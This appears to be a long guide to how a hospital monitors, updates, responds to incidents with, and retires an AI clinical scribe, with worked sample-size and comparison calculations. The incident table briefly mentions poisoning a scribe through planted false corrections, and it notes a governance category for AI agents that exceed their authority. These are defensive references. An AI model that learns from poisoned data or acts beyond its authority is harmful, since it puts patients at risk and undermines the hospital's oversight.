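Suppose 90% of a scribe's drafts are accurate, and the hospital wants to notice if that falls to 85%. It compares a sample of drafts from before the suspected fall with a sample from after it. By convention, it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and wants an 80% chance, called 80% power, of detecting a real fall. The number of drafts it needs in each period is:

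n = 7.85 × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 680

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm rate, the part in brackets reflects random variation, and 0.05 is the size of the fall. Because the formula divides by the square of the fall, detecting a small fall requires a very large sample.

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Cases in each period | Review time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
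| 88% | 3,840 | 640 hours |
| 85% | 680 | 113 hours |
| 80% | 200 | 33 hours |
| 70% | 60 | 10 hours |

*Artificial Authority* describes a study in which physicians took about ten minutes to grade an AI-written summary of a patient's records. Checking a scribe's draft against the full recording could take longer.

Serious errors are rarer, so detecting a change in their rate takes even larger samples. To detect a rise from 3% of drafts to 5%, the hospital would have to check about 1,500 drafts in each period, or 250 hours of work.

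For a 25-bed hospital with five doctors, even 113 hours is nearly three weeks of full-time work, and the hospital would have to repeat it for every new period. UC Davis had trouble reaching such numbers with 31 physicians. Taylor and colleagues asked each physician to rate 20 drafts, 620 in total, but received only 356 ratings despite reminders. Entering a rating took a median of only 38 seconds, but the physicians judged drafts of their own visits and could have forgotten what the draft left out.

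*Beyond Time Saved* suggests that doctors write their own brief version of 1 in 20 notes before they read the AI's draft, which makes omissions easier to spot. If each doctor writes 20 notes a day, the small hospital's five doctors would make five comparisons a day and reach 680 in about seven months. The 300-bed hospital's 100 doctors would need seven working days.

A small hospital should therefore not expect to detect gradual decline on its own. It can check about 60 drafts for a collapse in performance, watch for missing data, and combine its results with those of other hospitals that use the same version. Fourteen hospitals that each check 50 drafts would have 700 in total. The combined results would show whether the product had got worse overall, but could miss a problem at one hospital.

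### Can another AI do the checking?

In the study where physicians took ten minutes to grade each summary, an AI judge (a second model that grades the first one's output) took 22 seconds, and its scores agreed well with theirs. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that such judges do little better than chance at spotting what a scribe's note leaves out. Omissions were the most common error at UC Davis, occurring in 18% of rated drafts.

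The researchers' explanation is that an omission leaves the judge no text to check. They expected better results if the judge had something concrete to look for. A hospital could give it a list of every drug, allergy and symptom mentioned in the recording, but someone would first have to check that the list was complete.

AI judges may be more useful for finding invented statements. The same researchers audited three commercial scribes and found that two had described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations.

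A vendor can spread the cost of careful testing over all its customers. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how the records company Canvas Medical tested seven versions of its own AI scribe, Hyperscribe. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours writing and checking scoring criteria for 823 cases. At the researchers' figure of $29.50 for each set of criteria, that work cost about $92,000. Scoring a new version by computer then cost about $3,600. The median score rose from 84% to 95% over the seven versions.

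The company evaluated its own product, so a hospital should treat the scores with some caution. It would still make sense for the hospital to ask any scribe vendor for comparable results with each new version, and to focus its own testing on what the vendor can't test, such as the habits of the hospital's doctors and the accents of its patients.

### Results for each patient group

An average can hide a serious decline in a small group. Suppose an AI scribe is right in 92% of visits without an interpreter and 72% of visits with one, and one visit in ten involves an interpreter. Overall accuracy is 90%. If accuracy with interpreters then drops to 52%, overall accuracy falls only to 88%, and the hospital would need to check 3,840 drafts in each period to detect the change.

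If the hospital sampled interpreter visits separately, about 90 drafts in each period would be enough. A hospital should therefore check a larger share of the drafts from small groups than from large ones. The council recommends tracking results by age, gender, race, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. For a scribe, language, accent and the use of an interpreter may matter more, and the hospital has to add these itself.

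To detect a fall from 90% to 85% in each of five groups, the hospital needs a total of 3,400 drafts in each period. Running five separate tests raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 23%, from 5% for a single test. Keeping it near 5% would take about 5,100 drafts. Most hospitals can't review that many, so they should choose the one or two groups where they have the most reason to expect trouble.

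### Setting an alarm and responding to it

The council wants hospitals to set thresholds for acceptable variation but suggests no figures. A common way to set them is with a control chart, which Mayo also uses. The hospital plots a result every week or month and investigates if it falls outside limits based on past variation, often three standard deviations from the average. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* describes a clinic programme that set a lower limit of 48%, three standard deviations below the average, for how often doctors used a scribe.

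Suppose a hospital checks 50 drafts a month and normally finds errors in five. An alarm set three standard deviations above that average would go off at 12 drafts with errors, and one set two standard deviations above it would go off at 10.

| Alarm at | Average time between false alarms | Average wait if accuracy falls to 85% | Chance of an alarm in the first month if accuracy falls to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
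| 10 errors | 3.4 years | 5 months | 96% |
| 12 errors | 26 years | 16 months | 86% |

The lower limit is clearly better here. An unnecessary investigation every few years is a small price for noticing a decline eleven months sooner.

The contract needs a threshold too. The council's sample clause on drift requires the vendor to notify the hospital if performance falls by more than "[X%] from baseline", but leaves the number blank. Even a 5% limit could be too loose. If 97% of drafts have no serious error, a 5% fall takes that share to about 92%, so serious errors could rise from 3% to nearly 8% before the vendor had to report anything. The clause should set a maximum rate of serious errors instead.

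When an alarm goes off, the hospital should first find out whether the vendor has updated the product and whether any input data is missing. At Mayo, one tool's weekly count of scans dropped to zero because someone had changed a scan type's name and the software no longer recognised it. If neither check explains the alarm, the hospital can review another 100 or 200 cases, with extra cases from the group that seems affected. The council calls for revalidation once drift exceeds the threshold. Meanwhile, the business owner can limit the tool to uses that still work well, or switch it off if its errors could hurt someone before the review is finished.

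### Checking an update

Appendix I of the guide covers the tests that follow an update, upgrade or other change. Together with Phase 4, it gives a hospital this procedure:

1. The vendor sends release notes that list the changes, known risks, effects on settings and the tests it has run.
2. IT and the business owner decide how much testing the update needs.
3. IT installs it in the test environment and checks its functions, its connections to other systems, its security and the model's performance.
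4. The business owner and IT approve the release.
5. IT installs it in the live system during a maintenance window and immediately checks the critical security and privacy settings.
6. Staff test the live system and watch for unexpected behaviour.

The council is inconsistent about step 3. Phase 4 and the sample contract call for testing every update in a test environment, but Appendix I lets a hospital rely on the vendor's tests if the tool is simple and the risk is low. Appendix I is more realistic, since a test environment costs money and few hospitals would build one for a meeting scheduler. For the scribe, a new language model should always count as a substantial change. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* recommends recording the exact model version that the organisation validated and reassessing performance after any substantive update.

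Step 5 is included because major updates can return settings to the vendor's defaults. An update might extend the scribe's storage of audio from 30 days to a year, let the vendor use recordings to improve its product, or turn on the billing-code suggestions that the hospital had left off. The notes would look the same, so doctors would have no reason to report a problem. The council calls checking settings after every update "non-negotiable".

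The easiest way to check whether an update changed any settings is to export them before and after the update and have a short program list the differences. If the product can't export its settings, someone has to compare each screen with the values in the inventory.

### The hours before the settings are restored

The council tells hospitals to plan for the time between an update and the correction of any settings it changed, but doesn't say what the plan should contain. Suppose an update at 2 a.m. changes the AI scribe's privacy settings, and IT doesn't check them until 8 a.m. In those six hours, the emergency department records 30 visits. IT can correct the settings in a minute, but the vendor may already have copied the recordings into its training data.

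The safest plan for an AI scribe is to keep it off until someone has checked the settings, and have doctors type their notes in the meantime. Switching off a sepsis alert is riskier. If its update can't wait until IT staff are present, the ward could check vital signs more often until the staff have tested the update.

The hospital should first check the settings whose effects it can't undo, such as those that let data leave the hospital or let the AI act without approval. If any of these is wrong, the hospital should list every patient affected since the update and tell the vendor in writing to delete or set aside those patients' data.

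### Cloud products that the hospital can't hold back

Steps 3 and 4 assume that the hospital decides when to install an update, but a cloud vendor may move all its customers to a new model on the same night. According to Zhou and colleagues, product updates are often unannounced, so the hospital may not know about the change. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) makes the same point about changes to a model's weights. It also recommends that hospitals evaluate related models when one model shows a weakness, so a problem with the scribe could be a reason to test the discharge-letter tool.

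The hospital can detect some changes by running the same test consultations through the scribe every week and keeping the drafts. Reusing the recordings removes much of the random variation between samples, so the test needs fewer cases. Suppose the test has 100 consultations and, after a suspected update, 10 drafts that used to be right are wrong and 2 that used to be wrong are right. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven among the 12 changed drafts only about 4% of the time.

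A language model can write different drafts from the same recording, so the hospital should first repeat the test on an unchanged version to see how much the drafts normally vary. The hospital could record actors to avoid storing real patients' voices, but staged conversations may be too easy a test. In Shah and colleagues' study, clinicians recognized 86% of the synthetic cases as synthetic and described the dialogue as too polished, with nobody interrupting.

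Fixed recordings also can't reveal drift in the hospital's own patients, so they don't replace the monthly sample. If the recordings show that an update has made the notes worse, the hospital can at least switch off the scribe or the changed feature, provided the contract allows it.

### Updates to medical devices

Some changes to a medical device need a new FDA submission, which is a problem for manufacturers that want to retrain their AI often. The FDA therefore lets them submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and what effects they could have. If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

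A plan for stroke-detection software might, for example, let the maker retrain it on images from new scanners as long as it still catches at least 90% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. The maker would probably need a new submission to sell the software for use in children if the plan didn't cover that use. The FDA's guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

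The council's reference list cites the FDA's 2023 draft guidance on predetermined change control plans, which is two versions out of date. The FDA replaced the draft with a final version in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024), and the current version is from August 2025.

An authorised plan makes it more important for the hospital to check updates, because the device can change without a new FDA review. After an update, the stroke software might pass the maker's test on a fixed set of scans but miss more strokes than before on the hospital's older scanner. Before buying a device, the hospital should ask whether it has a plan, which changes the plan allows and how the maker will announce them. The plans don't help with the scribe, because its vendor can change the model without asking the FDA.

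## Responding when the AI fails or is attacked

Phase 5 of the Health Sector Coordinating Council's process covers incidents, which the council expects despite careful testing and monitoring. The council names six kinds. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Kind of incident | Example | Who would probably notice first |
|---|---|---|
| Security breach | Thieves copy the scribe vendor's transcripts | The vendor's security staff |
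| Loss of accuracy | The sepsis alert misses cases because laboratory results arrive late | Nurses, or whoever counts missing data |
| Biased output | The scribe garbles notes for patients with one accent | Someone who checks that group's notes separately |
| Poisoned data or another attack on the model | The scribe learns from false corrections that someone planted | Possibly nobody, until a doctor sees a pattern |
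| False output | A draft describes an examination that never took place | The doctor who signs it |
| Privacy breach | One patient's details appear in another's note | The doctor or the patient |

Ordinary security tools look for signs of an intrusion, such as a login from an unfamiliar country, known malware or a large file transfer. A theft of transcripts may produce such signs, but an AI scribe's record of an examination that never happened doesn't, because the right doctor has logged in to the right product and a file of the usual size has gone to the usual place. Brady (2026) reports in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that scribes' mistakes can be hard to detect and can lead to medical errors.

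The Health Sector Coordinating Council's glossary defines an "adverse AI event" as harm, a risk of harm or a near miss that an AI system contributed to, whether or not an attacker was involved. But the April guide's responsibility matrix assigns detection to security and IT staff. A pharmacist who notices a missing allergy will probably file a patient-safety report, which those staff may never read. The hospital should send any safety report that mentions an AI tool to both the security team and the tool's business owner.

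The Health Sector Coordinating Council's governance guide has a different list of six categories. It adds flaws in a supplier's model and AI agents that exceed their authority, but it has no separate categories for bias or false output. Its closest category, model failure, depends on performance falling below a threshold, and a single invented dose would hardly change average performance. A hospital could keep the April list and add the guide's two new categories.

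### Limiting the tool before shutting it down

The council recommends a graduated response with four steps: limit use, restrict inputs and outputs, reduce functions, and shut the tool down. It wants a plan for continuing clinical care at each step but doesn't say what clinicians should do. For the ambient scribe, the plan might be:

| Step | What IT or the vendor does | What doctors do |
|---|---|---|
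| Limit use | Caps the number of recordings per hour | Use the scribe for long visits and type short notes |
| Restrict inputs and outputs | Blocks scanned letters and removes drugs and allergies from drafts | Enter drugs and allergies themselves |
| Reduce functions | Turns off drafting but keeps the transcript | Write the note from the transcript |
| Shut down | Stops all recording | Type or dictate notes, and see fewer patients if necessary |

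Limiting use works best against an attacker who needs thousands of queries to extract data. It does little about a faulty model, since halving the drafts only halves the errors. The hospital should therefore go straight to the first step that removes the danger.

The steps suit a sepsis alert less well, because capping its use would leave some patients unmonitored. IT could first block out-of-date laboratory results, then stop the alert from paging doctors while still letting nurses see the scores. After a shutdown, nurses would check vital signs more often and calculate a risk score by hand. They may be out of practice, so the governance guide calls for testing the manual procedure at least once a year.

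### A worked example: the missing allergies

Suppose the scribe's vendor moves all its customers to a new language model without notice. The new drafts read well but sometimes leave out drug allergies.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 11 p.m. | The vendor switches models |
| Tuesday | Doctors sign about 2,000 notes, and no alarm goes off |
| Wednesday, 3 p.m. | A pharmacist asks a patient about allergies before giving him amoxicillin. He told his doctor on Tuesday that he is allergic to penicillin, but his chart doesn't mention it. She files a safety report |
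| Wednesday, 4 p.m. | IT reruns 30 test recordings that mention an allergy. Six drafts leave it out, and none did the week before |
| Wednesday, 5 p.m. | The medical chief orders a shutdown. IT saves the settings and logs and calls the vendor, which confirms the change and stops deleting recordings |
| Thursday | Staff find the affected notes and call the patients at greatest risk |
| Friday | The vendor restores the old model, and the hospital tests it |
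| Monday | Ten doctors start using the scribe again |
| Wednesday | The other 90 doctors follow |

The hospital was lucky that the pharmacist asked. Suppose allergies come up in 30% of visits and the new model omits them from a fifth of the drafts for those visits. That adds errors to 6% of all drafts. In the hospital's monthly check of 50 drafts, reviewers would find about eight errors instead of the usual five, still fewer than the ten that trigger an alarm. The weekly rerun of test recordings would have revealed the problem sooner, but perhaps not for several more days.

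Under the council's test, a hospital suspends a tool if the risk of harm outweighs the benefit of keeping it running. The hospital could keep using the scribe and tell doctors to enter allergies themselves, but on Wednesday afternoon nobody knows what else the new model leaves out, so a shutdown is safer. If the scribe normally saves each doctor half an hour a day, the doctors together lose about 190 hours over four working days without it.

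**Finding notes that omit an allergy** is harder than finding notes that contain a wrong word, because staff can't search the notes for missing text. They have to search the transcripts for words such as "allergic" and "rash" and compare the results with the signed notes. About 1,200 of the 4,000 transcripts from Tuesday and Wednesday mention an allergy. Checking them at two minutes each takes 40 hours, or a ten-hour day for four people.

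Of those 1,200 drafts, 240 leave out the allergy. If doctors missed 40% of the omissions, as they did with the planted errors in the hospital's earlier trial, 96 signed notes lack the allergy. Most of these patients have it in the chart's separate allergy list, which the hospital's prescribing software checks. If ten don't, staff should call those ten first and review everything doctors have prescribed for them since the visit.

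This search works only if the vendor still has the transcripts. If the vendor deleted them as soon as a doctor signed the note, thieves would have less to steal, but the hospital might have to contact all 4,000 patients. Keeping transcripts for a few weeks is a reasonable compromise.

**Correcting the records** means adding a dated correction to each note, signed by the doctor who saw the patient. The original text should remain visible because another doctor may have relied on it. The hospital also has to send corrections to anyone who received a copy, such as a specialist or a nursing home.

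### Why rollback is harder for AI

With ordinary software on its own computers, a hospital can often reinstall the previous version and expect it to work as before. The council warns that returning to an earlier AI model is more complex, for several reasons:

- The vendor may have rewritten its instructions to suit the new model. The old model with the new instructions is a combination that nobody has tested.
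- If someone poisoned the training data months ago, the previous version may be corrupted too.
- The hospital may have changed since it tested the old version, for example by opening a children's clinic.
- The update may have fixed a security flaw, which returns with the old version.

The council therefore recommends a shortened revalidation of the restored model in its current environment.

The responsibility matrix assigns rollback, which means restoring an earlier version of the model, to the hospital's IT team and the vendor, but they may not be able to do it. If the model runs on the hospital's own servers, IT can restore a copy it kept. If it runs on the vendor's servers, only the vendor can restore the earlier version. The example scribe uses a model from a fourth party, the model developer, so the vendor can switch back only while the developer still offers the old version. After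 that, only the developer can restore it, and the hospital can't demand this because it has no contract with the developer.

Before launch, the hospital should ask whether the vendor can stay on a fixed model version, how long the developer will keep that version available, and whether the vendor has tested a substitute model. The council also recommends including vendors in exercises that simulate a rollback. A useful exercise would be to call the vendor's support line on a Friday evening and ask who can restore the previous week's model.

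The sample contract also has a loophole in its rollback clause, which requires the vendor to help if an update causes "system instability or performance degradation". If an update reduced total errors but increased serious ones, the vendor could argue that performance had improved. The hospital should add any increase in serious errors as a ground for rollback.

If the old model is gone, the vendor could add an instruction to list every allergy or a program that checks each draft against the transcript. The hospital would have to test the changed system as a new version.

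### Deciding to resume

After a serious incident, the council's sample contract requires the vendor to explain the cause, prove that it has fixed the flaws and update its security risk assessment. The vendor's security chief must also certify that the systems are safe to reconnect. If attackers may have entered the vendor's own systems, an independent tester must confirm that they are gone. These conditions suit a break-in, but the security chief's certification doesn't show whether the scribe is recording patients' allergies.

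The governance guide's conditions fit this case better. The hospital must test the model against its original benchmarks and against data from the period of the incident, and clinicians must decide which patients need follow-up. The guide also requires the hospital to identify and fix the root cause, but with a language model, the vendor may never learn why the new version left out allergies. Removing that version should be enough to resume, provided the vendor doesn't release it again without testing for this fault.

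The 30 test recordings are too few for this decision. If the restored model omits no allergies in 30 drafts, its true omission rate could still be about 10%. If it omits none in 300 drafts, the rate is probably below 1%. The hospital can take 300 recordings from the 1,200 it has just searched, and checking the new drafts takes about ten hours.

### Who must be told

The council tells organisations to check federal and state reporting rules but doesn't give the thresholds or deadlines in the two main federal rules. These are HIPAA's breach rule, which covers patient data, and 21 CFR Part 803, an FDA regulation that covers harm from medical devices.

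| Event | Who reports | To whom, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of unsecured PHI, 500 or more people | The hospital | Patients and HHS, within 60 days of discovery; also the news media if more than 500 live in one state |
| Breach of unsecured PHI, fewer than 500 people | The hospital | Patients within 60 days; HHS within 60 days after the end of the year |
| Death that a device may have caused or contributed to | The hospital | The FDA and the manufacturer, within 10 working days |
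| Serious injury of the same kind | The hospital | The manufacturer, within 10 working days, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown |
| Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction that a manufacturer learns of | The manufacturer | The FDA, usually within 30 days |

If FDA-regulated stroke-detection software misses a stroke after an update and the patient dies, the hospital must report the death if the software may have contributed to it. If a radiologist catches the stroke in time, the hospital may report the malfunction but doesn't have to. The manufacturer must report the malfunction if the same fault would be likely to cause a death or serious injury next time.

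The missing allergies fall under neither rule. Nobody saw data they shouldn't have, and the council classes ambient scribes as tools the FDA doesn't regulate. Neither rule would have required a report even if the patient had taken the amoxicillin and died. The sample contract requires the vendor to notify "applicable regulatory authorities" of deaths and injuries, but an unregulated scribe may have no such authority. Some states require hospitals to report certain serious medication errors, and hospitals can report voluntarily to patient safety organisations, which collect such cases confidentially.

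This gap matters because the same update reached all the vendor's customers, and another hospital may not have a pharmacist who asks the right question. A hospital should require its vendor to tell every customer promptly about any fault that could injure a patient, and should keep the right to warn other hospitals itself.

### The Xsolis breach

The reporting rules also affect which failures become public. HHS lists large data breaches on a website, while an AI scribe's errors may be known only to the hospital and the vendor. One of the best-documented recent incidents at an AI vendor is therefore a data theft, the 2026 breach at Xsolis, which affected about 1.4 million patients.

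Xsolis (2026) reports that an attacker used a phishing email to get into its systems on 20 January. The company discovered the intrusion two days later, ended the attacker's access and isolated the affected accounts and machines. By then the attacker had copied files that may have included names, Social Security numbers and medical treatment information. Xsolis announced the breach on 5 June, 134 days after discovering it. In The HIPAA Journal, Alder names nine affected health systems, including Mayo Clinic and UW Medicine.

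Xsolis' *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), its letter to patients, says only that the company "recently" informed their health care providers, so the notices don't establish whether anyone missed a HIPAA deadline. Under the council's suggested two-day limit, hospitals would have heard about the breach by 24 January. That would have been too late to stop the theft, but they could have pressed for names and warned patients sooner.

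Sending less data would probably have helped more. The council's sample BAA limits a vendor to the minimum patient data it needs, and Xsolis, which helps judge whether care is necessary, can probably do most of its work without Social Security numbers. Multi-factor authentication, which the council also requires, might have stopped the attacker from using a stolen password, although the notices don't say whether Xsolis already had it. Tests for prompt injection or bias would have made no difference.

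A hospital whose inventory recorded the vendor's name and the data the vendor received could have started its own review without waiting for a list of patients.

### When the hospital has no contract

Containment is harder when staff use a tool the hospital never approved. Diaz (2026), in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*, reports that a worker at Johns Hopkins put patient data into an unapproved AI tool. The incident led to an investigation and offers of credit monitoring. Because it began with a staff member rather than a vendor failure, the most relevant steps in the guide are banning staff from putting patient data into public tools, searching for shadow AI and blocking unapproved services.

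An earlier case in Canada shows how hard it can be to get data back. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, a former physician's AI scribe joined an Ontario hospital's online meeting about liver patients and recorded it. The hospital told the physician to ask the scribe's vendor, Otter.ai, to delete the recording, but he didn't respond, according to a letter from the province's privacy commissioner reproduced in the AI Incident Database. A hospital in this position should also write to the vendor directly, but without a contract it may have no quick way to make the vendor delete the data or prove that it has.

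## Replacing or retiring a tool

Phase 6, the last phase of the Health Sector Coordinating Council's process, begins when a vendor announces that it will discontinue a product or the hospital decides to stop using it. It can also begin without warning if the vendor goes bankrupt or another company withdraws a model the product depends on.

The council wants the vendor's notice to state when full support and security patches will end, what the replacement options are, and what help is available with moving data. The hospital then decides whether to replace the tool, exports its data, shuts the tool down and has the vendor destroy any data it still holds. The council lists shutdown and destruction before the new tool's arrival, but it also wants the hospital to compare the two tools' outputs, so the hospital should keep the old tool running until it has finished that comparison.

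### Twelve to eighteen months' notice

The council advises hospitals to negotiate at least 12 to 18 months' notice in the initial contract. A vendor can agree to this for its own product, but the ambient scribe runs on another company's language model. The table compares four model suppliers. It draws on Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the retirement policies of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google Cloud, and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's announcements to developers.

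| Supplier | Notice in its policy | Examples from 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | 60 to 189 days, and never more than 62 since December 2025 |
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised ones, and as little as 2 weeks for previews | 6 months for GPT-5, 3 months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 |
| Google | No fixed period; Google Cloud sets a date once a newer version is out | For direct users of the Gemini service, 29 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14 days for Gemini 4 Argon |
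| Microsoft, which resells other companies' models | Date set at launch, usually 18 months ahead, with a reminder at least 60 days before | GPT-4.1 listed for retirement 18 months after its release |

OpenAI's three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 looks too short under its own policy, and a developer on OpenAI's forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice". The policy allows faster retirement for safety or compliance, but OpenAI cited neither reason in its announcement. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, only four old models with declining use got a full year's notice.

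Microsoft comes closest to the council's minimum, but only for a vendor that adopts a model on the day it launches. A vendor that adopts it nine months later has nine months left. Microsoft grants no extensions and names the replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, so nobody can test the replacement earlier.

Models don't last long enough for the 18 months' notice that the council advises. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 a year after the date in the model's name, and GPT-5 will have lasted 16 months when OpenAI shuts it down on 11 December 2026. On Google Cloud, most recent Gemini models have been retired 12 to 16 months after release.

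Speech models, which a scribe also needs, change just as quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI told users of one transcription model to move to a newer version by 20 January 2027. Five weeks later, it announced that the newer version would shut down on 26 February 2027.

### What a scribe vendor can promise

A scribe vendor that rents its model can't honestly promise to keep the same model for 18 months, but it can promise to keep offering the scribe, to pass on the developer's retirement notice within two working days, and to give the hospital time with the new model before the switch. The hospital should put the last two promises in a separate clause, because the vendor could otherwise replace the model every year without breaking its promise to keep offering the scribe.

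Customers may have little time to test a replacement. Anthropic announced on 23 November 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. If a vendor needs six weeks to adapt its instructions to another model and test the result, its customers have 18 days in January for their own tests.

A vendor has a few ways to delay replacing a model. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity on a model after its shutdown date. The same model can also have different retirement dates at different suppliers. Microsoft listed GPT-4.1 for retirement on 14 October 2026, three months before OpenAI's date. A vendor could also use a model with publicly downloadable weights for as long as it likes, but would have to run and secure the model itself.

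Customising a rented model makes the vendor more dependent on the developer. At OpenAI, a customised version shuts down when its base model does. A vendor that has trained one on doctors' corrections must then repeat the training on another model, and after 6 January 2027 it cannot do this through OpenAI's self-service system.

Some suppliers replace a retired model with another instead of stopping the service. Releasebot reports that Google has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December 2026. Microsoft upgrades many customers automatically but lets them choose to have the service stop instead. Stopping is safer for an AI scribe, because doctors notice at once and can type their notes. The hospital should ask its vendor to turn off automatic upgrades wherever the supplier allows it.

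Switching to a replacement may also mean breaking a promise about where the data goes. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, the maker of a family wellness app complained that the recommended replacements couldn't process data in Canada, which the app required. Google added a newer model in Canada on 9 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

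### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Customers regained access on 1 July.

The two models were presumably Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which had come out three days earlier. Anthropic lists both as safe from retirement until at least 9 June 2027, so a vendor that planned by the published dates would have had no warning. It is unknown whether any health product stopped working, but few could have come to depend on such new models.

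If the example hospital's scribe had instead depended on an established model and had no substitute, the hospital's 100 doctors would have typed their notes on the twelve weekdays from 15 to 30 June. At half an hour each per day, that is 600 hours. Shorter interruptions happen too. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, developers describe a model that rejected their requests as "no longer available" before its retirement date and then became available again.

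A substitute model helps with a sudden loss, while a long notice period does not. The vendor needs a BAA with the substitute's developer, instructions adapted to the model, and recent test results. An older Anthropic model might have been enough in June, since the withdrawal covered only the two newest. A model from another developer is the better choice, because it also helps if the original developer has an outage or goes bankrupt.

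### Replace it or stop

The council wants the hospital to ask whether it still needs a scribe before looking for a new one. By now the hospital knows how much time the scribe saves, and if the saving is small, shorter note templates may be the better replacement. The hospital could also keep the old tool after its security patches end, but that is a poor option for software that records patients, and it won't work if the vendor switches off its servers.

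If the hospital replaces the scribe, the council allows a faster vendor evaluation. The hospital can skip questions about the new vendor's ethics board, but it still needs the BAA, the training ban and the test results.

The old vendor holds several kinds of data, and the hospital has to decide what to do with each.

| Data | What the hospital could do |
|---|---|
| Signed notes | Check that all of them are in its own records system |
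| Drafts and doctors' corrections | Archive them if a lawsuit or retention rule requires it |
| Audio and transcripts | Let the vendor delete them on schedule, except those needed for a lawsuit or the comparison |
| Doctors' templates and custom vocabulary | Export them for the new scribe |
| Access logs and update history | Archive them, in case someone later asks who opened a recording or which model wrote a note |

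The council calls for exports in open formats and a check that they are complete. If a hospital's own logs show 400,000 drafts in a year and the export contains 396,000, staff should find the other 4,000 while the vendor still has a reason to help. A hospital that exports its templates and logs every few months also loses less if the vendor goes bankrupt.

### Comparing the old scribe with the new one

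The council wants the replacement to perform at least as well as the old tool but doesn't specify a test. No test can prove that two tools are exactly equal, so the hospital first has to decide how much worse it will allow the new one to be.

Suppose serious errors appear in 3% of the old scribe's drafts, and the hospital decides to accept an increase of less than two percentage points. It could then proceed as follows:

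1. Sign a BAA with the new vendor and ask patients to agree that both companies may process the recording.
2. Run the same 700 consultations through both scribes, including some with interpreters and strong accents.
3. Remove the product names, shuffle the drafts, and have clinicians compare each with the recording.
4. Count the drafts with a wrong or missing dose, drug or allergy, a missing negative finding, or an invented examination.

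The results might be:

| | New scribe correct | New scribe has a serious error |
|---|---|---|
| Old scribe correct | 662 | 17 |
| Old scribe has a serious error | 14 | 7 |

The old scribe made serious errors in 21 drafts (3.0%) and the new one in 24 (3.4%). Only the consultations where one scribe failed and the other didn't affect the difference. With *b* = 17, *c* = 14 and *n* = 700, the highest increase that is still plausible, at the usual one-sided 95% level, is:

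(b − c)/n + 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n ≈ 0.4% + 1.3% = 1.7%

This is below two points, so the new scribe passes. It could fail on a smaller sample with nearly the same error rates. If the new scribe alone got 7 of 300 consultations wrong and the old one alone got 6 wrong, the limit would be 2.3 points, which is too high. The hospital shouldn't treat "we found no significant difference" as a pass, because a very small test will rarely find one.

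At 15 minutes per consultation, the review takes 175 hours, or a little over a week for four people. If the scribes are equally good, the new one has about an 80% chance of passing.

A limit of two percentage points may be too generous. The hospital's doctors write 2,000 notes a day, so a two-point increase would add 40 drafts with serious errors a day. If doctors missed 40% of them, as in the earlier trial, 16 more faulty notes a day would enter patients' records. A one-point limit would be safer, but testing for it would take about 2,700 consultations. A reasonable compromise is to keep the two-point limit and also reject the new scribe if it clearly does worse on allergies or doses, or for patients who need an interpreter.

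A 25-bed hospital can't spare 175 hours, but it could ask the vendor for a similar comparison from a larger customer and add a small check of its own.

### Shutting down and destroying the data

After the comparison, the hospital can move one department at a time to the new scribe. IT then closes the old accounts, removes the app from doctors' phones, and cancels the access keys and firewall exceptions that let the vendor connect to the records system. If a key is forgotten, anyone who later breaks into the old vendor's systems could use it to get into the hospital's records.

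The council wants the vendor to destroy the hospital's data in live databases, backups, training sets, logs and caches. The vendor should follow NIST SP 800-88, a federal standard for erasing data, or an equivalent, and certify the result. The council also wants the hospital to confirm the destruction of any AI models that contain its data, but doesn't explain how.

The guide links to Revision 1 of the standard, from 2014. NIST replaced it with Revision 2 in September 2025, seven months before the guide came out. Both revisions cover storage media such as disks and memory chips. A vendor can use their methods to erase a file of model weights, but neither revision has a method for removing one patient's influence from a model that stays in use. So a vendor could have a truthful certificate of erasure for its disks and still sell a model it trained on the hospital's recordings.

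### Why deleting a record doesn't change the model

If a clinic calculates the average blood pressure of 1,000 patients and then deletes one patient's file, the calculated average stays the same. Someone who still knew that patient's reading could subtract it, but this isn't possible with a language model. Training on one record slightly changes a huge number of weights, and each later change depends on the weights that earlier records produced. No particular group of weights holds the patient's record, so it can't be removed by deleting weights.

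If nobody trained a model on the transcripts, the hospital can focus on stored copies. If the vendor trained a model only for this hospital, the vendor can delete that model and every saved version of it.

The hard case is a speech model that the vendor trained on recordings from 500 customers. Deleting the model would take the scribe away from all of them, so the vendor will probably refuse. HIPAA requires a BAA to provide for the return or destruction of PHI at the end of the contract "if feasible", and otherwise for its continued protection. The vendor could also argue, then, that removing PHI from a model isn't feasible.

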